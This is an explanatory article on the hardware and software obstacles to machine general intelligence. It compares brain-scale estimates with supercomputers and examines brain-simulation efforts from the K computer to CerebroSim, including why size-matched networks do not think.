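# Replicating Human General Intelligence in Machines: Brain-Scale Computing and the Problem of Specifying Cognition

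## What would a machine have to reproduce to match a human brain?

Human general intelligence is people's ability to perform a wide range of mental tasks, from following a conversation to proving a theorem, and to learn new ones as needed. Researchers have tried to build machines with this ability since the 1950s and now usually call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI).

People have given two reasons why it is hard to build a machine that matches a human brain. The hardware reason is that computers lacked the brain's processing power. The software reason is that nobody could write down what the brain does in a form that a machine could follow. Both assume some standard for what counts as a match.

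### Which abilities count

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, offers a workable standard. A machine matches the brain if it can perform the cognitive tasks the brain can, where a task is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average referee's.

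General intelligence here means performing the range of cognitive tasks that people perform. Only inputs and outputs count, so consciousness is not required. If a task also needs a body, only the brain's part in it matters. The machine has to match one ordinary brain, so it need not equal both the best physicist and the best novelist.

Other definitions use different standards. OpenAI's founding charter ties AGI to economic output, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify. Some forecasters use a stricter standard, requiring systems to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is closer to Carlsmith. It tests the abilities that well-educated people commonly have, and omits motor skills and economic value. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes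 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale of generality, on which a level-four system handles most human cognitive domains and a level-five system handles all of them.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a definition of general intelligence based on it contradicts itself. This is a fair criticism of the word "general", but it does not affect whether a machine can do what people do, because the human range of tasks is a definite target even if it is a narrow part of all possible tasks.

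### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain works largely through neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron's branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away from the cell body. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of charged atoms on its two sides, which produces a voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly, producing an electrical pulse called a spike.

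The spike travels down the axon to its synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, a thin gap separates the two cells. The arriving spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron. This moves the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Whether a spike triggers a release is partly a matter of chance, with a probability that ranges from below 10% at some release sites to above 90% at others.

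Modellers often represent the expected effect of one spike at a synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse. Neuroscientists call such changes synaptic plasticity and think they underlie much of learning and memory. Neurons also change how readily they respond to their inputs, and synapses form and disappear. A machine that copied the brain's wiring once and then held it fixed would therefore lack much of what lets a person learn.

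The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, place about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is less certain than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, gives 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

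Estimates of the number of synapses vary more than estimates of the number of neurons. Carlsmith found that most fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> in the whole brain. The best estimate for a single region is 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17 per cent, in the neocortex, the six-layered tissue that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. The tenfold range in synapse estimates matters far more for comparisons with computers than the uncertainty about neurons, because most estimates of the brain's computation count spikes arriving at synapses.

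The brain's signalling also involves more than spikes and synapses. Neurons release neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and influence whole groups of cells. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought only supported neurons, may take part in processing too. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a central open question which of these details a faithful model needs.

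### Operations, memory and machine scales

Computer engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. A petascale machine performs at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A person doing one sum each second would need about 32 million years to do what that machine does in one second. An exascale machine is a thousand times faster, at 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

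Petascale speed is now ordinary among supercomputers. The slowest machine on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest runs at 2.857 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Five machines have reached exascale. TOP500 (2026), which compiles the list, puts the fastest, LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops.

Those speeds come from a benchmark that suits fast processors. On a second benchmark, HPCG, which depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, one per cent of its headline figure. The gap matters for any comparison with brains because even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data. A machine also needs enough memory to store the data. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes for its synaptic weights. Izhikevich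 did not have that much memory, so the program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every time step.

The same problem arises in simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model needs roughly 0.1 petaflops and one to two terabytes of memory. A single high-end graphics chip is fast enough, but the largest had only 288 gigabytes of memory when they wrote. They conclude that memory and the links between chips, rather than speed, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. The problem takes a different form in a living brain, where the same tissue handles long-term memory and processing.

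FLOP/s is also hard to apply to a brain because neurons do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) stresses, any figure for them is a translation of what they do into such arithmetic. Counting one operation each time a neuron might fire gives a very different answer from counting the operations a computer needs to model the same cell's behaviour in detail.

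### Copying, writing rules and training

Suppose that the machine is fast enough and has the memory. It still needs software, and there are three broad ways to get it.

The most literal approach is to copy the brain's mechanism. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and build a model of its parts and connections. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the founding roadmap for this approach, argue that researchers would not have to understand the brain as a whole. They would need a database of its low-level structure and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. Researchers can know how a piece of cortex responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. On this view, they could learn every component and interaction and still not know how these produce intelligence.

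A programmer can instead try to codify cognition, which means stating what the mind does in rules explicit enough for a machine to follow, without anything resembling a neuron. Writing these rules requires the understanding that copying the brain is meant to avoid. For example, to write rules for judging a scientific paper, somebody must be able to say how a good referee judges one.

Engineers can also train a system, which requires neither a brain scan nor hand-written rules. They build an adjustable system, give it examples or a way of scoring its attempts, and let an automatic procedure alter it until it performs well. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself, without anyone writing its strategy. Carlsmith describes training as turning computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make.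 Creating a system this way takes much more computation than running it afterwards.

The objection that nobody can write down what the brain does therefore applies most strongly to writing rules. Copying the brain requires a description only of its parts, and training a machine requires a way to tell good performance from bad.

### Simulation and emulation

A machine could give the same answers as a person for different reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which also mimics the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail.

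They give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have a state x(t) at time t. With input I, the state changes by a rule f, and the system produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as the original's rule f once each state of one system has been paired with a state of the other. Brains do not fit this strict definition because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a looser test, in which an emulation must stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

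Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model, a system that learns to produce text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

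This thought experiment shows that imitation falls short of reproducing a particular person. General intelligence, understood as the ability to perform a range of tasks, is a less demanding target. A machine that writes sound code and competent reviews meets that standard, whatever its internal workings, if it also copes with problems unlike those it learned from. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mere simulation to fail on such unfamiliar problems.

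Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely to mean any computer run of a network of model neurons, whether or not its output resembles a brain's. The 2013 spiking network simulation on Japan's K computer, which tracked the spikes of individual simplified neurons, is a simulation in this looser sense.

### Hardware and software as separate obstacles

The hardware claim is that no available computer has enough speed and memory to do what the brain does, even with the right program. The software claim is that nobody can produce that program, even for a computer of unlimited power. The mild form of the software claim is that nobody has produced it yet, and the strong form is that nobody ever could.

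The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that software can be missing even when hardware is plentiful. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At four million operations per second per neuron, the upper figure that Zanichelli and colleagues use for a mouse neuron, simulating all of them would take about 1.2 billion operations per second, which any laptop can provide. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could not point to a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models reproduced specific behaviours. A wiring map leaves out much of what a modeller needs, including the molecular detail that determines each synapse's strength.

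Conversely, a complete and correct description of a human brain, down to the random behaviour of single molecules, would solve the software problem but not the hardware problem. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running it would take about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, while LineShine reaches about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Their case for emulation rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. They note that the thesis, even if true, does not make the computation feasible.

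In practice, the two obstacles, computing power and software, are harder to separate. Better software can do the same task with fewer operations, so how much computing power is enough depends on the program. Engineers with more computing power can also train programs that they could not have written by hand, so a lack of good software in one decade may partly have been a lack of hardware to train it on. Carlsmith qualifies the study's main estimate with "given the right software" and warns that even a correct figure would not mean that machines as capable as the brain were close.

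## How did the K computer compare with the brain?

The K computer was a supercomputer that Fujitsu built in Kobe for RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Its name comes from *kei*, the Japanese word for ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>), its designers' target for operations per second. In June 2011, while still unfinished, it reached 8.2 petaflops and became the world's fastest computer, with more computing power than the next five combined, according to TOP500.

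*Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (Helias, Kunkel and colleagues, 2012) reports that the finished K computer had 88,128 processors with eight cores each, 1.4 petabytes of memory and a theoretical peak of 11.28 petaflops. It reached 10.5 petaflops on the benchmark that ranks supercomputers and drew about 12.7 megawatts, according to *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020). RIKEN shut it down in August 2019.

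### The press comparisons of 2011

In 2011 two publications compared K with the human brain and came to opposite conclusions. In *Computers versus Brains*, published in *Scientific American*, Fischetti reported that K computed four times faster than the brain and held ten times as much data. The technology site TechRadar put the brain at 100 petaflops or more and mentioned estimates as high as 1,000, roughly ten to a hundred times the 10 petaflops that K was about to reach.

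Both publications had access to the same measured speed for K, so the disagreement comes from the figure for the brain. Fischetti's text doesn't give one. In a forum thread that Hamlet53 (2011) opened under the article's title, *Computers versus Brains*, one reader refers to a brain capable of 2.2 billion megaflops, or 2.2 petaflops. Dividing K's 8.2 petaflops by 2.2 gives 3.7, close to the published factor of four. The same reader asked how anyone had measured the brain's megaflops, which Fischetti's text does not explain.

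In an online companion to the article, *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, Fischetti (2011) wrote that supercomputers can store more than the brain and solve a single equation faster, but that even the fastest cannot match the brain's overall processing power. This conflicts with the article's claim, because 8.2 petaflops was K's overall processing power, the total for all its processors working at once.

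TechRadar did not explain its figures either. It attributed 10 petaflops to "some pundits" and at least 100 petaflops to a consensus. The top of its range matches an IBM research group's estimate. *Living Together* (2017) cites that group as saying that a full simulation of the human brain would need more than an exaflop. Simulating the brain may take far more computing power than doing what the brain does. TechRadar also quoted Thore Graepel, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, who doubted that anybody knew the brain's computing power and thought its architecture was too different from a computer's for easy comparison.

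The claim that K had ten times the brain's storage is no more certain, because it depends on how the brain stores data. TechRadar calculated that the brain would hold five to ten gigabytes if it stored one bit in each neuron, but hundreds of terabytes or even petabytes if it stored data in its synapses. These estimates differ by a factor of at least ten thousand.

### The simulation of 2013

Two years later, a team led by Markus Diesmann, working with Abigail Morrison, both of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, used K to simulate 1.73 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN announced the result on 2 August 2013 in *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer*. The simulation used 82,944 of K's processors and about one petabyte of memory. K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity, so it ran about 2,400 times slower than a living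 network would.

Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues published the full account a year later in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (2014). They describe the press release as a preliminary report and give slightly larger numbers of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Building the network took 793 seconds, and simulating one second of its activity took 2,482 seconds. At K's usual power draw, simulating that one second would have used almost nine megawatt-hours of electricity.

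The team used NEST, free software that also runs on laptops. It simulated simple "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which have no branching dendrites and little more than a single voltage. That voltage drifts back towards its resting level between incoming spikes and resets whenever the neuron fires. The program updated every neuron in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory, meaning that their spikes pushed other neurons towards firing. The rest were inhibitory and had the opposite effect. The neurons had otherwise identical properties. Each received connections from about 6,000 others, picked at random, and a stream of random outside input kept the network active. A neuron fired about 4.5 times a second, at irregular intervals.

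Synapses between two excitatory neurons were plastic, meaning their strength changed with the timing of spikes in the two neurons. These made up 64% of all synapses, and each took 24 bytes of memory. Eight bytes held the synapse's strength and eight held a running trace of recent spikes. Six recorded the receiving neuron, the type of synapse and the delay before a spike took effect, and two were padding. The remaining synapses had fixed strengths and took 16 bytes each.

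RIKEN said the simulation was meant to test the limits of the software and of K, not to provide new insight into the brain. Random wiring suited that purpose because it is the hardest case for the software, which cannot save memory by exploiting patterns in the connections. The random wiring also meant that the network had no task to perform, so there was no performance to compare with a person's.

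The team also could not watch the network learn, although most of its synapses could change. Kunkel and colleagues note that synaptic plasticity takes minutes to hours of biological time. At the speed of the 2014 run, simulating one hour would have taken all of K more than three months.

### Why memory set the size of the network

The researchers chose 1.86 billion neurons because that was how many they could fit in memory, not for a biological reason. They predicted the largest possible network from a mathematical model of the program's memory use, then checked the prediction with trial runs on a single node, which is one processor with its own 16 gigabytes of memory. Kunkel and colleagues write that storing all the synapses, rather than the computation, limits the number of neurons per core.

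The synapses filled only about a quarter of the petabyte. Much of the rest held the data used to keep track of them. K ran eight parallel strands of the program, called threads, on each node, for a total of more than 660,000. A neuron with 6,000 randomly scattered targets therefore had no target on about 99% of the threads. But whenever a neuron fired, every thread had to check whether it held any of that neuron's targets, so every thread kept a record that covered all the neurons in the network.

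According to the team's memory model, such a record takes about a third of a byte per neuron. Across 1.86 billion neurons and 660,000 threads, that adds up to about 0.4 petabytes, more than the synapses themselves used. The neurons, at roughly 1,100 bytes each, needed about two terabytes, or 0.2% of the memory in use.

The program's design therefore had a large effect on how big a network K could hold. In the previous version of NEST, an isolated synapse took 48 bytes and the structures around it took another 136. The new version cut total memory use to less than a third on the largest machines. In 2009, IBM's group had simulated 1.62 billion neurons, with about 5,700 synapses each, in less than 0.144 petabytes, about a seventh of what the K run needed. This was possible because IBM's network had a modular structure that the program could store compactly. The Jülich and RIKEN team wanted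 software that could handle any wiring, which took more memory.

### What "1% of the brain" meant

RIKEN described the simulated network as 1% of the network in the brain. Its 1.73 billion neurons were 2% of the brain's 86 billion. Its 10.4 trillion synapses were 1% of 10<sup>15</sup>, the upper end of the usual range of estimates for the brain, but 10% of 10<sup>14</sup>, the lower end. They were about 6% of the 164 trillion in the best estimate for the neocortex alone.

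Members of the same team later gave a much higher percentage. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) describes simulations of this size as covering about 10% of the human cortex, assuming the cortex has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Fischetti had reported an IBM simulation with about 10 trillion synapses as 4.5% of the brain, assuming a total near 200 trillion. Networks with almost the same number of synapses were therefore described as 1%, 4.5% or 10%, depending on the total used for comparison.

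The percentage describes how much of a brain-sized network fitted into K's memory. It does not account for speed, and K ran even this fraction 2,400 times slower than real time. Some readers nevertheless took the percentage for a measure of performance. In *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain*, McOwan (2013) wrote that the simulation approximated about 1% of the brain's raw processing power. TOP500 ran a headline to the effect that an 83,000-processor supercomputer could match only 1% of a brain.

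Diesmann's forecast in the press release also concerned size. Diesmann reasoned that if a petascale computer could represent 1% of the brain's network, an exascale computer could simulate all of it at the level of individual neurons and synapses. A hundred machines like K would indeed have a combined speed of about one exaflop. Diesmann did not predict that the simulation would run as fast as a living brain.

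### From the slowdown to a figure for the brain

Adding that requirement gives an estimate of the computing power needed for a brain in real time. K's benchmark speed was 10.5 petaflops. To run the 2013 network in real time, a machine would have to be 2,400 times faster, at about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. To run a network 100 times larger, it would need another factor of 100:

10.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 2,400 × 100 ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

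This is more than a thousand times the speed of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in November 2026. It is also 2.5 million times Carlsmith's preferred estimate for the brain, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts. If the extrapolation were sound, hardware would still be an enormous obstacle.

One weakness is the factor of 100, which falls to 10 if the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. A more serious problem is the assumption that K was doing arithmetic the network required for all 40 minutes. If it was not, the slowdown does not measure how much computation the network needs.

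Counting synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse, provides a check. With 11.1 trillion synapses and 4.5 spikes per neuron per second, the network produced about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> synaptic events in one second of simulated activity. In the 2,482 seconds the run took, K could have performed about 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations at its benchmark speed, or roughly 500,000 for each synaptic event.

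A simple synapse needs far fewer operations than that. To process an event, the program looks up the synapse's strength, adjusts it if the synapse is plastic, and adds it to the input of the receiving neuron. Helias and colleagues estimate that plasticity adds only a few operations.

The whole run also required little arithmetic. Kunkel and colleagues report that updating a neuron takes on the order of 10 floating-point operations per time step. With 10,000 steps in a simulated second, 1.86 billion neurons require about 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. Helias and colleagues estimate that the synapses add a comparable amount, for a total of about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. At its benchmark speed, K could have finished that arithmetic in about 0.04 seconds, but the run took more than 60,000 times as long.

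Extrapolating from the same simulation to a network 100 times larger therefore gives two very different estimates, about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s based on the arithmetic and 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> based on the slowdown. The lower figure better reflects the computation in this model, but neither figure measures the brain's. The model left out dendrites, neuromodulators and glia, and including them would take more operations.

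### Where the 40 minutes went

Most of the program's work was finding data in memory. When a neuron fired, the software reported the spike to every node in use. Each thread then checked every spike against its record of which neurons had targets on that thread. The network produced more than eight billion spikes in its one second of simulated activity, and only about one in 110 had a target on any given thread.

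Even a useful spike was slow to process. Its synapse could be almost anywhere in the node's memory, so the processor could not fetch the data in advance and often had to wait for it. Kunkel and colleagues found evidence of this delay when they ran the same networks on the old and new versions of NEST. Both versions performed the same neuron and synapse updates, but the new one was usually faster, especially on large machines. The researchers attribute much of the gain to smaller data structures, more of which fit into the fast memory close to the processor.

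K's design did not suit this kind of work. Helias and colleagues point out that most supercomputers are designed mainly for arithmetic speed, while brain simulations need large memories and fast access to them. Each of K's processors could perform 128 billion operations per second, but a link between nodes carried only five gigabytes per second. A processor could have done about 200 operations in the time it took to send one eight-byte number over such a link.

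Kunkel and colleagues caution against judging network simulations by FLOP/s. They note that a program using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers without an exponent, would score zero on that measure even though it could still simulate a network.

The slowdown seems to depend on software, since better software reduced it on K itself. Jordan and colleagues rewrote NEST so that each node received only the spikes it needed, then ran a network of the same general type with 1.51 billion neurons and 16.8 trillion synapses. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) report in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* that simulating one second of its activity took about 800 seconds. The new program handled about 1.5 times as many synapses as the earlier one in a third of the time.

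Scaling that run up to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses gives an estimate for the brain of about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. This is a fifth of the earlier figure because programmers had changed how the computer passes messages between its processors.

A network's wiring also affects the result. Yamaura and colleagues cite a model of the cortex with 24.5 trillion synapses that took 322 seconds to simulate one second of biological time on about three-quarters of K. The simulation leaves out plasticity, and its software relies on most connections being short, so that each node exchanges spikes mainly with its neighbours. For this model, the same calculation gives about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

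Estimates based on Yamaura and colleagues' own simulation of the cerebellum also depend on whether it is scaled up by neurons or synapses. The simulation had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and it ran 578 times slower than real time. Scaling it up to the brain's 86 billion neurons implies about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, while scaling it up to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses implies about 10<sup>21</sup>, more than a hundred times as much.

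## Why does a simulated network as large as a human brain not think?

Simulated networks now have as many neurons as a human brain. None of them can follow a conversation or learn a task, and the people who build them do not claim they can. A brain's abilities depend on which of its neurons connect, how strongly, and how those connections change with experience. Nobody has measured these things across a whole human brain, so modellers use random numbers for most of the missing values.

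### Reaching the brain's number of neurons

The version of NEST used for the 2013 run on the K computer could not have simulated a much larger network, because each thread's record of the whole network took up too much memory. Jordan and colleagues removed this limit in 2018 by dividing the record in two. The node that holds a neuron stores the locations of that neuron's targets, and each receiving node stores only its own synapses. Memory use per node then stays roughly constant as the network and the machine grow together.

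Markus Diesmann, who led the 2013 run, was also on this team. They assumed that the human cortex has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which would take 1.6 petabytes to store at 16 bytes each. They expected exascale machines to allow the first simulation of the full human cortex at the level of single cells, if the software could use those machines fully.

A group centred on Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes this "Digital Brain", which had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Simulating one second of biological time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. K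 had needed 2,482 seconds for a network with 46 times fewer neurons.

The group fit the model into memory by giving each neuron few connections. The GPUs had about 0.22 petabytes of memory between them, a sixth of what K had. Neurons in the cortex had 1,000 incoming synapses on average, while those in the cerebellum, which make up four-fifths of the total, had only 100. These averages give about 24 trillion connections, half the published figure. The two numbers agree if each connection is counted twice, once for each of two receptor types. Lu and colleagues note that real neurons can have as many as 10,000 synapses, and attribute the shortfall to limits on memory access and communication.

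Diesmann's colleagues at Jülich and their Italian partners took on the harder task of storing every synapse individually. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) say in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Digital Brain does not do this. In their version of NEST, each GPU builds its own part of the network without exchanging messages with the others. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The operator's rules limited larger runs.

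From these results they project that JUPITER, Jülich's new supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, about as many as the human cortex has. JUPITER has since reached one exaflop, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026), which used it for weather and climate research.

The largest of these networks ran in China. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. It sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1.1% of those nodes' theoretical peak of 120.6 trillion operations per second each. LineShine reaches a similarly low share of its peak on the HPCG benchmark, which also depends heavily on moving data.

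The messages that carry spikes averaged only 357 bytes in the simulation, while LineShine's links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Sent separately, messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The program therefore bundles messages that share the next stop on their route. It also uses the time that a spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike is not due for many time steps, it can cross the machine while the processors do other work. With these changes, the program ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication routines. Within each node, finding the synapses that a spike reaches is still limited mainly by memory.

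### The 2013 prediction about exascale machines

In 2013, Diesmann predicted that an exascale computer could simulate the brain's whole network. This has come true for neurons, but whether it has for synapses depends on how many the brain is assumed to have. CerebroSim has reached 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which is the whole brain if the total is 10<sup>14</sup> but only 10% of it if the total is RIKEN's figure of 10<sup>15</sup>.

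The lower total seems too low. CerebroSim's neurons have about 1,160 synapses each, near the bottom of the usual range, and its entire simulated brain has fewer synapses than the 164 trillion estimated for the neocortex alone. None of these runs has therefore simulated even the human cortex with its full estimated number of connections.

Memory remains part of the reason. At 16 bytes each, 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would fill 16 petabytes, and LineShine's nodes have about 13 in total. A somewhat larger machine or more compact storage would remove this shortfall. But even ten times as many synapses would not make the network think if the program selected them in the same way.

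### What brain scans leave to chance

Feng and colleagues built their network from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels, 19,968 of them in this model. One kind of scan measures the grey matter in each voxel, and this sets the number of neurons there. Another kind tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and this sets the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. Using these numbers and probabilities, the program draws the individual connections, their strengths and their delays at random.

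A table of probabilities for every pair of voxels has about 400 million entries. If 100 trillion synapses were divided evenly among them, each entry would cover 250,000 synapses. The scans do not show which cells in one voxel connect to which cells in the other. As Lu and colleagues point out, the scans do not show the direction of connections either, although signals at most synapses travel only one way.

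Feng and colleagues used this randomness to save memory. Their program regenerates random synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program uses the neuron's identity and a few other values to compute a seed, the starting point for a random number generator, which then produces the same targets, strengths and delays as before. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

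The method works only because the synapses never change. If experience strengthened a synapse, its new strength would no longer follow from the seed, and the program would have to store it. A network that a program can rebuild from seeds and a table of probabilities therefore holds nothing learned from experience.

Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Lu and colleagues also left it out. K's earlier, much smaller network did have plastic synapses, so in this respect the larger simulations are less like a brain.

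CerebroSim had no mental task to perform. Feng and colleagues show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a part of the cortex that handles touch, under normal conditions and under conditions meant to resemble epilepsy. The firing is steadier in the first case and more clustered in the second. The comparison may be useful for studying epilepsy, but it does not test intelligence.

The Digital Brain came closer to a mental task. A volunteer, one of the authors, looked at pictures and rated how pleasant each was during a functional MRI (fMRI) scan, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The researchers calculated what input would make the model's visual area reproduce the signal from the volunteer's visual area. They fed in that input, rather than the pictures themselves, and let the activity spread.

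The match was very close in the visual area, with a correlation above 0.98, but the researchers had fitted the model to the data there. Across the whole brain the average was 0.53. They then turned the model's activity into ratings with a statistical formula already fitted to the volunteer's own brain activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The network only passed activity from one region to others along plausible routes, since the volunteer's brain had done the visual processing and the formula produced the ratings.

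The fMRI data also could not show whether individual simulated neurons behaved realistically. A voxel in the model's cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons on average, and fMRI gives one signal for all of them. Lu and colleagues fitted the model using only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, then drew the full network from the same probability distributions. The larger network gave much the same fMRI signals. If a network 430 times smaller matches the scans, a good match is weak evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons behave like real ones.

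### The quarrel over IBM's cat

Scientists argued publicly about size and fidelity long before anyone simulated 86 billion neurons. In November 2009 IBM announced that a team led by Dharmendra Modha had simulated a network larger than a cat's cortex. This was IBM's compactly stored modular network of 1.62 billion neurons. Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, called the claim a hoax in an open letter to IBM. He objected that IBM's neurons were points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that the network was far less complex than even an ant's brain.

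IBM described the number of neurons and synapses correctly, but Markram was right that this number did not make the network a cat's brain. The word "scale" in such announcements can lead readers to assume that a network the size of a brain is equivalent to one.

Markram's own project focused on detail. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its most important recent model, a piece of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It has 60 types of cell, and each simulated neuron consists of many compartments with their own ion channels. But the researchers had no map of the real connections, so their program placed neurons in the tissue, joined them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched experiments. This method does not guarantee a realistic circuit, even if the individual neurons are realistic. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac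 criticised the result as realistic only in a statistical sense.

Simulating biological detail also takes a lot of computing power. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, K's successor, with nine million biologically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops on 145,728 nodes. CerebroSim has almost 10,000 times as many neurons but ran at only about three times that speed. The comparison is rough, because a program can also do less arithmetic per second and run for longer, but it shows that you can't tell much about a model from its neuron count.

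Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models of several species on ten dimensions, each from zero to three. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features did not appear in any model.

### What nobody has measured

To replace the random numbers with real ones, researchers would first need a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They make one by cutting dead tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

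The largest piece of human brain densely imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but the original release included only 104 cells that people had checked, and checking took more than three and a half hours per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

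A connectome would still lack molecular detail. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about its receptors and other molecules. They also miss many of the molecular differences between types of neuron, including which ion channels a cell has. A newer method, expansion microscopy, keeps molecular labels in place while swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses. One team used it to reconstruct all the neurons in a piece of mouse cortex measuring only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

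Neurons also affect each other outside their synapses. The mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 peptides, many of which act as chemical signals, and researchers have sensors for only a few of them. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring map, because the worm's neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

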